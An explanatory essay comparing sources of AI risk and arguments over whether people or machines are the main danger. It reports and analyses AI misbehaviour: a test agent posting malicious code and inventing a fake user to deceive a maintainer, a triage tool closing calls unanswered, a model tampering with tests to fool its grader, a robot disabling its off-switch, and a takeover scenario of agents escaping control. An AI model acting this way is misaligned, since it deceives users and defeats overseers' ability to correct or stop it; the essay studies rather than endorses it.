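# Human choice, misuse and machine behaviour as sources of AI risk

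## Sources of AI risk and ways to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that do tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising a face or judging which of two emergencies is more urgent. AI risk is the possibility that building or using such systems leads to harm. The computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and civil servants who work on the subject disagree about where the danger mainly comes from. Some point to the people who decide to use AI, or to those who make mistakes when they rely on it. Some worry most about criminals and hostile states. Others think the main problem is the systems themselves, because they fail or because they may pursue goals that nobody intended.

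Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount comes from vocabulary. Two writers can put the same accident in different categories, and when they argue about which category matters more, they often mean different things by "matters".

### One emergency line, six things that go wrong

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A city buys a tool that ranks emergency calls so that ambulances go first to the callers in greatest need.

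Human error is an unintended mistake by someone who builds an AI system, supplies data to it, operates it or reviews its output. For example, the tool looks up locations in an address register that a clerk forgot to update, and an ambulance drives to a street that the city renamed two years ago. The person at fault may be far from the harm, like this clerk, who has never spoken to a caller.

On another night the register is correct, but the tool ranks a stroke as a minor complaint and no warning appears on the dispatcher's screen. This is a malfunction, meaning that the system does its task wrongly without pursuing any other goal.

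An experienced dispatcher might have caught the stroke, but the city halved the control-room staff when it bought the tool. This was a deployment decision, a choice by the people in charge about whether, where and how fast to use an AI system, and with what checks. It differs from human error because the council did what it intended to do. It may have had good reasons, such as a budget that could not cover both the tool and the full staff.

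Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Suppose a man with a grudge then works out which words move a call up the list, and floods the line with false reports of heart attacks, so that real callers wait longer. He differs from the council because he intends harm, though the council's decision may well hurt more people.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not want. Suppose the vendor trains the tool to reduce recorded waiting times, and the tool learns to mark calls as closed before anyone has answered them. Recorded waiting times fall while people wait for help that is not coming. The tool is doing very well what its training rewarded, so it has not malfunctioned. "Pursuit" here means only that the system's behaviour steers towards one result (low recorded times) at the expense of the result people wanted (prompt ambulances).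 It does not imply malice or awareness.

Finally, structural risk arises from incentives and competition between actors, with no single actor or system at fault. Neighbouring cities see the excellent waiting times and hurry to buy the same tool and make the same cuts. A mayor who insists on a year of trials looks wasteful compared with a neighbouring mayor who skips them.

Malfunction and misalignment are both technical behaviour, meaning what the system itself does, and they can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The tool may have ranked the stroke call low because it misjudged that call. Or it may have learned in training to rank stroke calls low because they take a long time to handle and raise the average handling time. The dispatcher sees the same screen in both cases. Finding out which happened would require examining the pattern over many calls or how the vendor trained the tool.

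### How published schemes draw the lines

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to sort AI risks. One influential grid comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies how AI systems become dangerous. The grid has two rows for timing, before and after deployment, and four columns for cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment (for instance, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware) and independently, by which he means changes that originate in the system itself.

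*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a large catalogue of risks drawn from earlier frameworks, separates the causes in that table. It codes each risk by entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or unintentional) and timing (before or after deployment), with an "other" option under each. The team first called the entity category "cause", found that too broad to code consistently, and switched to "actor". A reviewer then objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since people kill with guns but guns are not actors. The objection is a good one, and renaming the category does not really resolve it, because a coder still has to decide whether the human or the AI caused a risk, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from the two together.

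A later adaptation of the grid shows why that choice can matter. *Astra* (2026) divides timing into development, deployment and usage, which usefully allows it to cover automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook problems it did not flag. But it also holds the AI system responsible whenever a failure is intrinsic to the design, and its example is a system that malfunctions because it is poorly adapted to local conditions. Adapting a system to local conditions is a human task. Under this rule, the city's neglected address register could be classed as the software's fault.

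*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents the thinking of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by the kind of remedy each needs, so it first distinguishes them by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user "intentionally instructs the AI system" to do something harmful that its developer does not want. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". In a mistake, the system "causes harm without realizing it". Structural risks are "harms arising from multi-agent dynamics" that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper uses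 "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that a model has absorbed in training as a sort of instinct.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts help to write, serves governments. Its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has three categories. There are risks from misuse, "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm"; from malfunctions, in which systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways"; and systemic risks, which come from "widespread deployment across society and the economy". (European Union law uses "systemic risk" for something else, the large-scale dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.)

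Both documents are about advanced or general-purpose AI. A tool that only ranks emergency calls is neither, but their definitions are general enough to apply to it.

| What goes wrong | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address register out of date | Human, unintentional | Mistake | Malfunction |
| Stroke ranked low without warning | AI, unintentional | Mistake | Malfunction |
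| City cuts staff | Human, intent debatable | No clear place | Systemic risk, loosely |
| Flood of false calls | Human, intentional | Misuse | Misuse |
| Tool closes calls unanswered | AI, intent debatable | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| Cities race to copy one another | Human, unintentional | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

Only the false calls get much the same label everywhere. Two of the three schemes count the clerk's lapse as a machine failure, because they classify by what the system did and the clerk acted earlier in the chain of events. The report to governments puts the tool that closes calls under the same heading as the misjudged stroke, whereas the DeepMind scheme puts them in separate categories with separate remedies. So if one author worries about "malfunctions" and another does not worry about "mistakes", they may not disagree. Bengio and colleagues also place loss of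 control, in which AI systems escape anyone's control, under malfunctions. The narrower sense of *malfunction* defined earlier would exclude a system that works smoothly towards the wrong end. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the report's first edition, argues that reliability and safety are related but different. The call-closing tool supports this, because it could close calls with perfect reliability and still be unsafe.

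The row for the staff cuts is hard to classify. The council did not instruct the tool to hurt anyone, so the cuts are not misuse. Nor are they a structural risk in the DeepMind paper's sense, since a different vote by this one council would have prevented the harm. The paper discusses deployment as a way to limit the damage from mistakes, and Shah and colleagues recommend staging it and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They say their four areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so the cuts can fall outside the scheme without contradicting it. In the international report, the glossary's account of systemic risk mentions changes to organisational practices, which fits the cuts, but the main text speaks of widespread deployment, which hardly describes one city. The entity-intent-timing grid counts an outcome as intentional if someone expected it while pursuing a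 goal, so whether the cuts qualify depends on whether the councillors foresaw slower help for some callers and accepted it. These schemes are poorly designed to record deployment decisions as a chief source of AI risk.

### Five meanings of "matters more"

Two city officials who accept every definition above can still disagree about priorities. They can't settle this with the catalogue, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or how severe each risk is. Yampolskiy ranks AI that someone has deliberately made malevolent as the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, since a designer with bad intentions can build in all the other faults too. He also thinks that the film plot in which machines become self-aware and rebel is probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. Danger, difficulty of defence and likelihood are separate measures, so a risk can rank first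 on one and last on another.

People who say that one source of AI risk matters more than another may mean at least five different things: that it causes harm more often, that each instance is more severe, that it is more likely to end in catastrophe, that someone deserves more blame for it, or that it is easier to reduce. Some made-up figures for the city show how a source can cause harm more often than another but less severely each time.

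| What goes wrong | Times a year | Deaths each time | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address register out of date | 300 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Stroke or similar case ranked low | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Flood of false calls | 0.1 (once a decade) | 20 | 2 |
| Tool closes calls unanswered | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |

The old register ranks first by frequency and the flood of false calls last, while the ranking by severity is the reverse. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, as the last column does, which gives a third ranking with the closed calls at the top. The city may never learn this, because a call closed by the tool is recorded as a success, so an official who counts logged incidents would find none caused by misalignment.

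The staff cuts have no row because they raise the toll in several rows, and the race between cities has none because it causes no single incident in this city. If a catastrophe is any event that kills at least a thousand people, nothing in the table comes close. But if 200 cities have rushed to install the same tool, an attacker who can flood one line can perhaps flood them all on the same night, and at 20 deaths per city that would kill 4,000 people. If the chance of such an attack is one in a thousand each year, the expected toll is four deaths a year across all the cities, or 0.02 per city, which is trivial beside the five from closed calls. It is still the only case here that would count as a catastrophe, and it requires both the attacker and the race. An official could reasonably ignore it if the aim is to reduce average deaths, or think about little else if the aim is to prevent catastrophes.

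The DeepMind paper concerns only harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. Shah and colleagues judge such harm much less likely to come from AI mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their plan. Because their judgement covers only catastrophic harm, it is not evidence that mistakes are rare or do little damage in total. A focus on catastrophe still leaves both misuse and misalignment to consider. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that well-aligned AGI, which does what its users want, creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

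Blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and what else they could have done. In the table, the clerk's register causes three deaths a year and the false caller two, yet hardly anyone would blame the clerk more. The councillors fall in between, and move closer to the caller if they read a warning about the cuts and voted for them anyway. On most views the tool itself deserves no blame, however many people die, though the vendor who chose recorded waiting times as its target may deserve a good deal. Ranking by blame will therefore tend to place human sources higher.

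In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) warn that the most blameworthy source may not be the best place to intervene. They argue that attention to misuse and accidents tends to stop at the last step before the harm, which favours measures such as punishing the culprit, even though the chain of causes usually runs further back and offers more places to break it. Imprisoning the false caller would not help the stroke patient, for example, while restoring the dispatchers might help in both cases.

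How easy a risk is to reduce depends on the cost and on who is trying to reduce it. If weekly updates to the register cost £20,000 a year and prevent nearly all of the three deaths, while a new training target costs £1 million a year and prevents five, the city should fix the register first, even though the closed calls kill more people. The council can vote to reverse its staff cuts, but the vendor cannot. Neither can stop the race, though a national government could set a minimum number of dispatchers for every city. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as much harder for an AI developer to address, because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions. A legislature might rank the same risks quite differently.

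A remedy for one source of risk can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they hold that this is not inevitable in principle. The emergency line has the same problem on a smaller scale. The obvious remedy for a tool that closes calls too early is to forbid it to close any call until a dispatcher has answered. But then every false report of a heart attack also stays in the queue, and the man with the grudge needs fewer calls to block the line.

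## Arguments that people, or the machines, are the main danger

People who argue in public about AI risk seldom say which of these measures they have in mind. They simply say that people are the danger, or that the machines are. Each side has several largely independent arguments, so a reader can accept one and reject another. For instance, someone can believe that AI is much more than a tool and still think the companies selling it are the main problem.

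### Whether AI is only a tool

The simplest reason for looking to people is that machines do nothing by themselves. Dominik Schlienger, a postdoctoral researcher whose work the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* summarises, defends a philosophical version of this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People write every line of software, and code, like any language, has meaning only through human practice.
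2. A computer is therefore an extension of human thinking. It is to the brain "what the hammer is to the hand".
3. An extension of human thinking cannot act independently.

Conclusion: the dangers of AI lie in how people make and use it.

Schlienger adds an accusation. Blaming the machine is convenient for those who profit from it, and it is "a cop-out from collective responsibility".

The philosopher Luciano Floridi reached a similar view from the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it down 16 hours later because users had taught it to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi wrote that Tay "worked no better than kitchen paper", since it absorbed whatever people sent it. Bryson and Kime, in *Just an Artifact*, accept that AI poses threats but hold that these are "not qualitatively different" from those of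 other artefacts, such as factories, advertising and weapons. As those examples show, an artefact can be extremely dangerous, so calling AI a tool does not establish how much harm it can do.

Schlienger's premise about code fits older software better than current AI. People write the program that trains a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that no programmer writes. The training program adjusts them automatically as it processes text and feedback. Schlienger could answer that the weights are still a human product because people chose the text and gave the feedback. That seems right, and it supports the idea that AI is an extension of human thinking, but it does not show that such an extension cannot act independently.

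"Independently" can refer to how a system's symbols get their meaning or to how its actions are chosen. Schlienger is mainly concerned with the first, arguing that a computer's symbols mean something only because people give them meaning. The safety question is whether a person chooses each thing the system does. A person using a hammer chooses every nail, but an AI agent takes a goal and carries out a series of actions towards it with little supervision. A manager who tells an agent to get a software change accepted may never see the messages it sends or know how it responded to a refusal.

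Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a standard method of training AI on people's ratings, gave an example of this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code, then created a fake user to persuade a human maintainer that the code was acceptable. The maintainer had to deal with the fake user's messages whether or not they "meant" anything in Schlienger's sense. Calling such an agent "only a tool" is therefore wrong if it implies that a person chose each step.

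However, Schlienger could drop the hammer comparison, and the claim that AI cannot act independently, and lose very little of the moral case against people who hide behind AI. When a dog bites a postman, we hold the owner responsible even though the owner did not choose the bite, because the owner kept the dog, knew what dogs are like and left the gate open. A company that releases an AI agent is in much the same position.

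### Users, companies and slow institutions

Other arguments for looking to people don't depend on what AI is. The journalist Joshua Keating is content to let AI be as autonomous as anyone likes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, is worried about the person who is supposed to check it. Governments reassure the public that a human will make the final decision to use force, and the human people imagine is someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's missile warning to be false and did not pass it on. Keating's argument against relying on a Petrov has this shape:

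1. Human approval protects people only if the human is willing and able to doubt the machine.
2. Automation bias makes such doubt less likely.
3. AI makes this worse, because it produces confident assessments whose sources are hard to see.

Much of the danger remains even when a human is in charge, and the bigger risk may come from how people behave around AI systems.

Keating supports the point about sources by quoting Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Schneider says there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". Keating's main example is a false report by an analyst using AI that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

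A rise in the human share of errors is no evidence that people have become more dangerous, which weakens one of Keating's supporting claims. He describes automation bias as a paradox in which total errors fall while the percentage attributable to humans rises. Suppose an intelligence unit makes 100 errors a year, 40 of them human, and after automating makes 20, 16 of them human. The human share has doubled from 40 to 80 per cent, but people make fewer than half as many mistakes as before, so the higher share is no evidence that the unit should go back to its old methods.

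The premise about automation bias is stronger, but it supports a slightly different conclusion from Keating's. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the software's output determines the outcome, which makes the software's quality more important. Keating makes a good case that human review is an unreliable remedy, but has not yet shown that the software is the smaller problem.

The claim that humans are the main danger also leaves open which humans are meant. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Decca Muldowney, both severe critics of the AI industry, say in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026) that their objection has nothing to do with "the personal ethics of the user". They object to the systems at large, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, in *How AI Fails Us*,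 likewise see a danger in the industry's ambition to build machines that outperform people and work without them, because it tends to concentrate power and decision-making in "an engineering elite". "Humans are the main danger" is a poor guide to action because it covers both a tired analyst and a company director, and training helps with the first problem but would do nothing about the second.

The most developed argument on this side is about institutions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent entity. (A superintelligent system is one far more capable than people at almost everything.)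 In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position after a year and a half of rapid progress. They now stress that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will probably go on improving quickly. The argument can be put like this:

1. AI changes society only as people and organisations put it to use.
2. People and organisations change slowly, even when the technology improves fast.
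3. The pace of change in society therefore depends more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

Conclusion: institutions have time to shape the outcome, and safety work should give them a central place.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument concerns where the outcome is decided, which is not quite the same as blaming people. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "is only one part". They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. They also point out that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics assume, as its chief executives do, that superintelligence would overcome all institutional obstacles.

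*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that the essay has remained popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong, since a correct view can also be popular because it is reassuring.

One better objection is that the slowness of institutions is partly a choice. Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, and they reasonably ask how to make testing faster. But each such improvement leaves people less time to notice mistakes, and an army at war or a company losing to a rival may be less careful than a hospital about removing these delays.

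The more serious objection is that the premise about use covers only AI that people adopt on purpose. A hospital must approve, buy and install a diagnostic system before it affects any patients. A criminal who uses AI to steal the hospital's passwords needs no such approval, and neither does an agent that escapes its developer's control. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence about how fast AI will change medicine, but much weaker evidence about misuse and misalignment.

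### Obedience and bad instructions

Some arguments sit between the two camps, because they trace the harm both to what people asked for and to what the machine did about it. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) takes its characters from films. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills the crew in order to carry out its mission. Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* series, attacks humanity in order to preserve itself. The essay argues that obedience like HAL's is the greater danger:

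1. An AI system pursues the objective that people give it.
2. People are remarkably bad at stating exactly what they want.
3. A system that pursues its objective perfectly may therefore do things that nobody wanted.
4. It does them at a scale and speed that human supervisors cannot match.

Conclusion: the most dangerous AI is the one "that obeys too well".

The essay's real-world examples vary in how well they support its argument. YouTube's recommendation system fits well. According to the essay, it maximised the time and attention viewers gave to videos, as intended, and did so by promoting controversy and misinformation. The sudden stock-market crash that the essay attributes to high-frequency trading programs fits less well. Each firm presumably set up its software to make a profit, and the crash came from many programs acting in the same market. That looks more like structural risk than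 a single machine following a bad instruction. The essay also mentions drones that might cut their own communication links if these interfered with a mission, but this example comes from simulations.

A bad objective may be a human error or a deployment decision, and the system that pursues it is misaligned. The essay can therefore be read as an argument about people or about machines, depending on whether a reader focuses on where the objective came from or on the system pursuing it. The essay describes both HAL and Skynet as cases of "misaligned optimization", which leaves little contrast between obeying and rebelling.

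The essay also compares AI to a genie that grants exactly what you ask for, which now seems old-fashioned. Its example is an AI that is told to eliminate poverty and eliminates the poor. This was a natural fear when programmers had to write out an objective by hand, but a current language model can explain that the person did not mean that. A system that understands what people meant may still not act on it, though, and the essay makes a stronger argument when it turns to training. It considers a system that learns that winning human approval matters more than being truthful or helpful. Such a system may flatter a user who asks for the truth. The strongest case for machine behaviour as the main danger begins with this kind of failure, in which a system does what training rewarded instead of what the user asked for.

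### Training a system to please its grader

Christiano's lectures gave this case a prominent hearing. The method he helped to invent, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and then adjusts the model so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. Developers also use automatic graders, for instance software tests that a program either passes or fails. The worry, as Field reports it, is that training of this kind gives a system an incentive to score well, which is not the same as teaching it to help. Spelled out, the argument goes:

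1. Developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores.
2. No score measures exactly what the developers want.
3. Some ways of scoring highly are therefore bad, such as hiding a mistake from the grader.
4. Training strengthens whatever scored highly, including the bad ways that the grader missed.
5. As systems become more capable, they find more of these ways, and human graders catch fewer.

Conclusion: developers can produce capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended, without anyone giving a bad instruction.

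This can happen to a careful developer, as an example with invented figures shows. A model gets one point if its program passes a test and none if it fails. Its honest programs pass 80 per cent of the time, so honest work earns 0.8 points on average. The model can also tamper with the test so that any program passes. The grader notices tampering one time in ten and gives it no points, so tampering earns 0.9 points on average, and training will favour it.

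The developer finds out and applies an ordinary engineering fix, a two-point penalty for tampering. Tampering now earns an average of 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7 points, which is less than honest work earns. But suppose the model also tries a subtler kind of tampering during training, which the grader notices only one time in a hundred. This earns an average of 0.99 minus 0.02, or 0.97 points, well above honest work, so well-hidden cheating is now the best strategy. The developer can improve the grader again, but this example doesn't show whether graders can keep up, which is the main question.

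The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and hosts the lectures, made the general point on the same occasion, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Christiano does not dismiss the engineering reply. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better graders and fixes for known tricks to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

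The argument has a gap, because a system could learn hundreds of narrow tricks, such as tampering with a test, without having any overall aim. To reach catastrophe, the argument also needs a system that pursues some result over a long time and in many different situations. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) says the usual argument that AI threatens human existence begins with the claim that if people build superhuman systems, any given one is likely to be "goal-directed". She reports the standard reasons for believing this, including that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally, but her purpose is to list weaknesses in the case. A shortcut learned in one kind of task is some evidence of a broader goal, but far from proof, and experiments on how far such behaviour spreads are directly relevant.

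### Harm without malice

The argument that machines are the main danger does not require a machine that hates us or is conscious. Many people find it hard to take seriously because it seems to, and its defenders sometimes encourage this impression. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of AI catastrophe, on AI systems that deceive their users: "we're pretty sure they knew that the thing they were saying was false". A sceptic who doubts that software knows anything may stop listening at that point, which would be a mistake because the argument does not depend on whether the systems knew.

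In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell responds to the suggestion that we could always switch off a dangerous machine. He argues that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it, because it is pursuing its objective and not because it "wants to stay alive".

Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver a parcel, and it compares plans solely by their chance of success. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It would succeed 70 per cent of the time if it left the switch alone and every time if it disabled the switch first, so it ranks disabling the switch higher. The calculation doesn't involve fear, resentment or a wish to live. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective, since a machine that is off can achieve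 very few of them.

For Russell's argument to hold, the robot must be able to work out that the switch matters and have a way to disable it, and its objective must give no weight to what people want done with the switch. Designers can try to change any of these conditions, for example by locking the switch away from the robot or training the robot to accept being turned off. The argument shows that malice is unnecessary, but not how often the other conditions will hold.

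Some unlikely people agree that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or malicious. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, told the sceptic Michael Shermer that a superintelligence could be a threat without consciousness or emotions. The Brookings essay approaches the issue from the other direction, but it also calls the question of Skynet's consciousness "beside the point". Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing AI companies over copyright, dismisses films about killer robots. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) repeats a judgement from 2024 that a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from "sci-fi-style malignant agency", and thinks that events since then have supported it. Surveys and headlines that contrast "human misuse" with "evil AI" leave out the version of the machine-first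 case that its more careful defenders hold.

### Too fast to correct

People make mistakes with every technology and usually correct them. The machine-first case is much stronger if AI removes the chance to do so, and Christiano argues that it may:

1. AI increasingly does the work of developing AI, so that capabilities may start to improve much faster than they do now.
2. Systems far more capable than people could act against their developers in ways that people would be slow to recognise and unable to undo.
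3. Companies and governments are not yet able to notice in time that things are going wrong, or to stop.

Conclusion: the first serious failure of control may also be the last.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that the automation of AI development is his main worry for the very short term. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario that follows. A large group of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the American government. This scenario starts on the developer's own computers, before any hospital or ministry has to decide whether to adopt anything, so the slowness of institutions, on which Kapoor and colleagues rely,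 would not delay it at the start.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that a system working against human control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary citizens might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its powers. He also said that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult".

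By "takeover" Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. In the definition that Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes, a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano has put several numbers on the danger, and they are easy to confuse:

| What might happen | By when | On what assumption | Christiano's estimate |
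|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Within one year | Development does not slow | About 1 in 3 |
| AI takeover | Within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | Within three years | Development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Misalignment ends normal life for you, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within one year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |

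The last figure comes from *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026). It can be higher than the figure for takeover in the same year without contradiction, because an AI disaster might wreck a great many lives without amounting to a takeover. All four figures are the judgements of one very well-informed person, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

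In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales objects that writers making arguments of this type have mostly tried to show that AI systems might seize a great deal of power, and few have argued that humans would therefore lose theirs. The second claim does not follow from the first, because power is not always a fixed quantity to be divided. An AI system that ran the electricity grid, for example, could give engineers more control over it than they have today. Christiano closes this gap by defining a takeover as a situation in which nobody can stop the systems. But then the estimate has to cover that much more demanding event, and evidence that AI is gaining power in some looser sense only partly supports the estimate.

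Kapoor and colleagues object on factual grounds. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on long, messy, open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Overthrowing a government is surely an open-ended task, and so is much of the research that is supposed to speed AI up. These results are strong evidence against Christiano's scenario happening with the agents the team tested, but weaker evidence against his actual claim, which concerns systems that might exist in six to twelve months. The team takes the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously and intends to repeat the tests as models improve, which seems the right response when the systems in dispute keep changing.

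### The people who train and release the machines

In Christiano's scenario, people still have to train the agents, give them access to the company's computers and carry on after the warning signs. Without those decisions, no system would game a grader or disable a switch. One might conclude that the argument for machines as the main danger overlooks these decisions, and that it really shows people to be the main danger.

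The more careful versions do not leave them out. Leonard Dung, one of the two philosophers who compared misalignment with misuse, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument of Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, rests on four premises, and the second is entirely about people:

1. It is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
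2. If it is possible, incentives and failures of coordination mean that people will build it.
3. Alignment is a hard technical problem, so some of those who build such AI may well build it misaligned.
4. Disempowering humanity would be useful for many different misaligned goals, so such a system would try to do it.

Without the premise about incentives, the conclusion doesn't follow, however difficult alignment turns out to be. Grace's list of reasons to expect goal-directed AI also involves people, since goal-directed behaviour is valuable mainly to those who will pay for it.

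Christiano's estimates depend on human choice in the same way. His coin-flip estimate applies if developers go as fast as they can. He hopes the true risk is lower because he hopes governments will slow them down, though he thinks it would remain "exceptionally high" even then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on AI companies' work to improve their algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now". In the interview with Patel, he says that security at the leading companies is too weak to keep their models and methods from being stolen. If a company waits until it has built a superintelligence and then tries to slow down, China could steal the system and carry on, and the company would feel unable to stop. He therefore wants a pause until companies can protect their secrets.

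Wilkins objects that Christiano's own choices undermine the warning, and asks why, if he believes it, he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind one of the companies in the race. The question is fair, and the answer may affect how far one trusts his numbers, but the argument about graders is equally sound or unsound whoever makes it. Someone who thinks that decisions inside AI companies matter most also has an obvious reason to want a vote on them.

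None of this shows that machine behaviour is unimportant. Every harm from a technology depends on someone's decision to build it, so that decision cannot explain why one system is more dangerous than another. Suppose a council approves two bridges on the same day, and one falls down because of a hidden flaw in its steel. The approval was necessary for the collapse, but it does not explain why the other bridge is still standing, so an engineer who wanted to prevent another collapse would examine the steel.

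The decision to release a system matters more if the people making it knew about the system's flaws or could have tested for them. Writers who see the machines as the main danger raise a problem that their opponents tend to miss. If nobody can reliably tell an aligned system from one that has learned to look aligned, no company can follow the advice to choose carefully which systems to release. Companies could still build more slowly or not build at all, but competition makes both difficult. Human choice determines whether the danger arises, but the systems' behaviour, and how hard it is to inspect, limits which choices would help.

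### Facts, time and blame

Much of the dispute is factual. People disagree about whether the tricks that systems learn in training develop into broader goals or mostly stay where they were learned, and whether human reviewers catch enough machine errors to be worth relying on. They also disagree about whether AI can soon do open-ended research, and whether a company could contain an agent that began to act against it. Evidence could change minds on both sides, though people may interpret the same evidence differently. In an October 2026 interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, the AI entrepreneur discussed recent incidents of agents going rogue and still thought the "doomers" were wrong. The following month, Christiano told an audience that the field's recent course had been "extremely alarming" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely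 reason you will die*).

Different time horizons used to explain more of the disagreement over whether people or machines are the main danger. The Brookings essay warns that a fixation on conscious machines risks delaying action on harms that are already happening, while Dung's argument covers the period up to 2100. A minister concerned with the next two years and a philosopher concerned with the next seventy-five could accept the same facts and still have different priorities. Christiano's estimates weaken that explanation. Suppose a takeover would kill one person in a hundred, or roughly 80 million people. If the chance of a takeover within a year is 10 per cent, the expected toll for that year is 8 million deaths. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected toll is 800. The minister can no longer set the problem aside as distant and has to decide which probability is nearer the truth,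 so the disagreement is now largely about facts.

Experiments can't settle the separate question of who deserves blame. Schlienger's charge of a cop-out is about responsibility, as is much of what Bender and Muldowney write. A reader can accept these arguments about responsibility as well as Christiano's account of training. Someone can consistently think that misaligned systems are the most likely route to a catastrophe and that the directors who ordered them built would deserve the blame.

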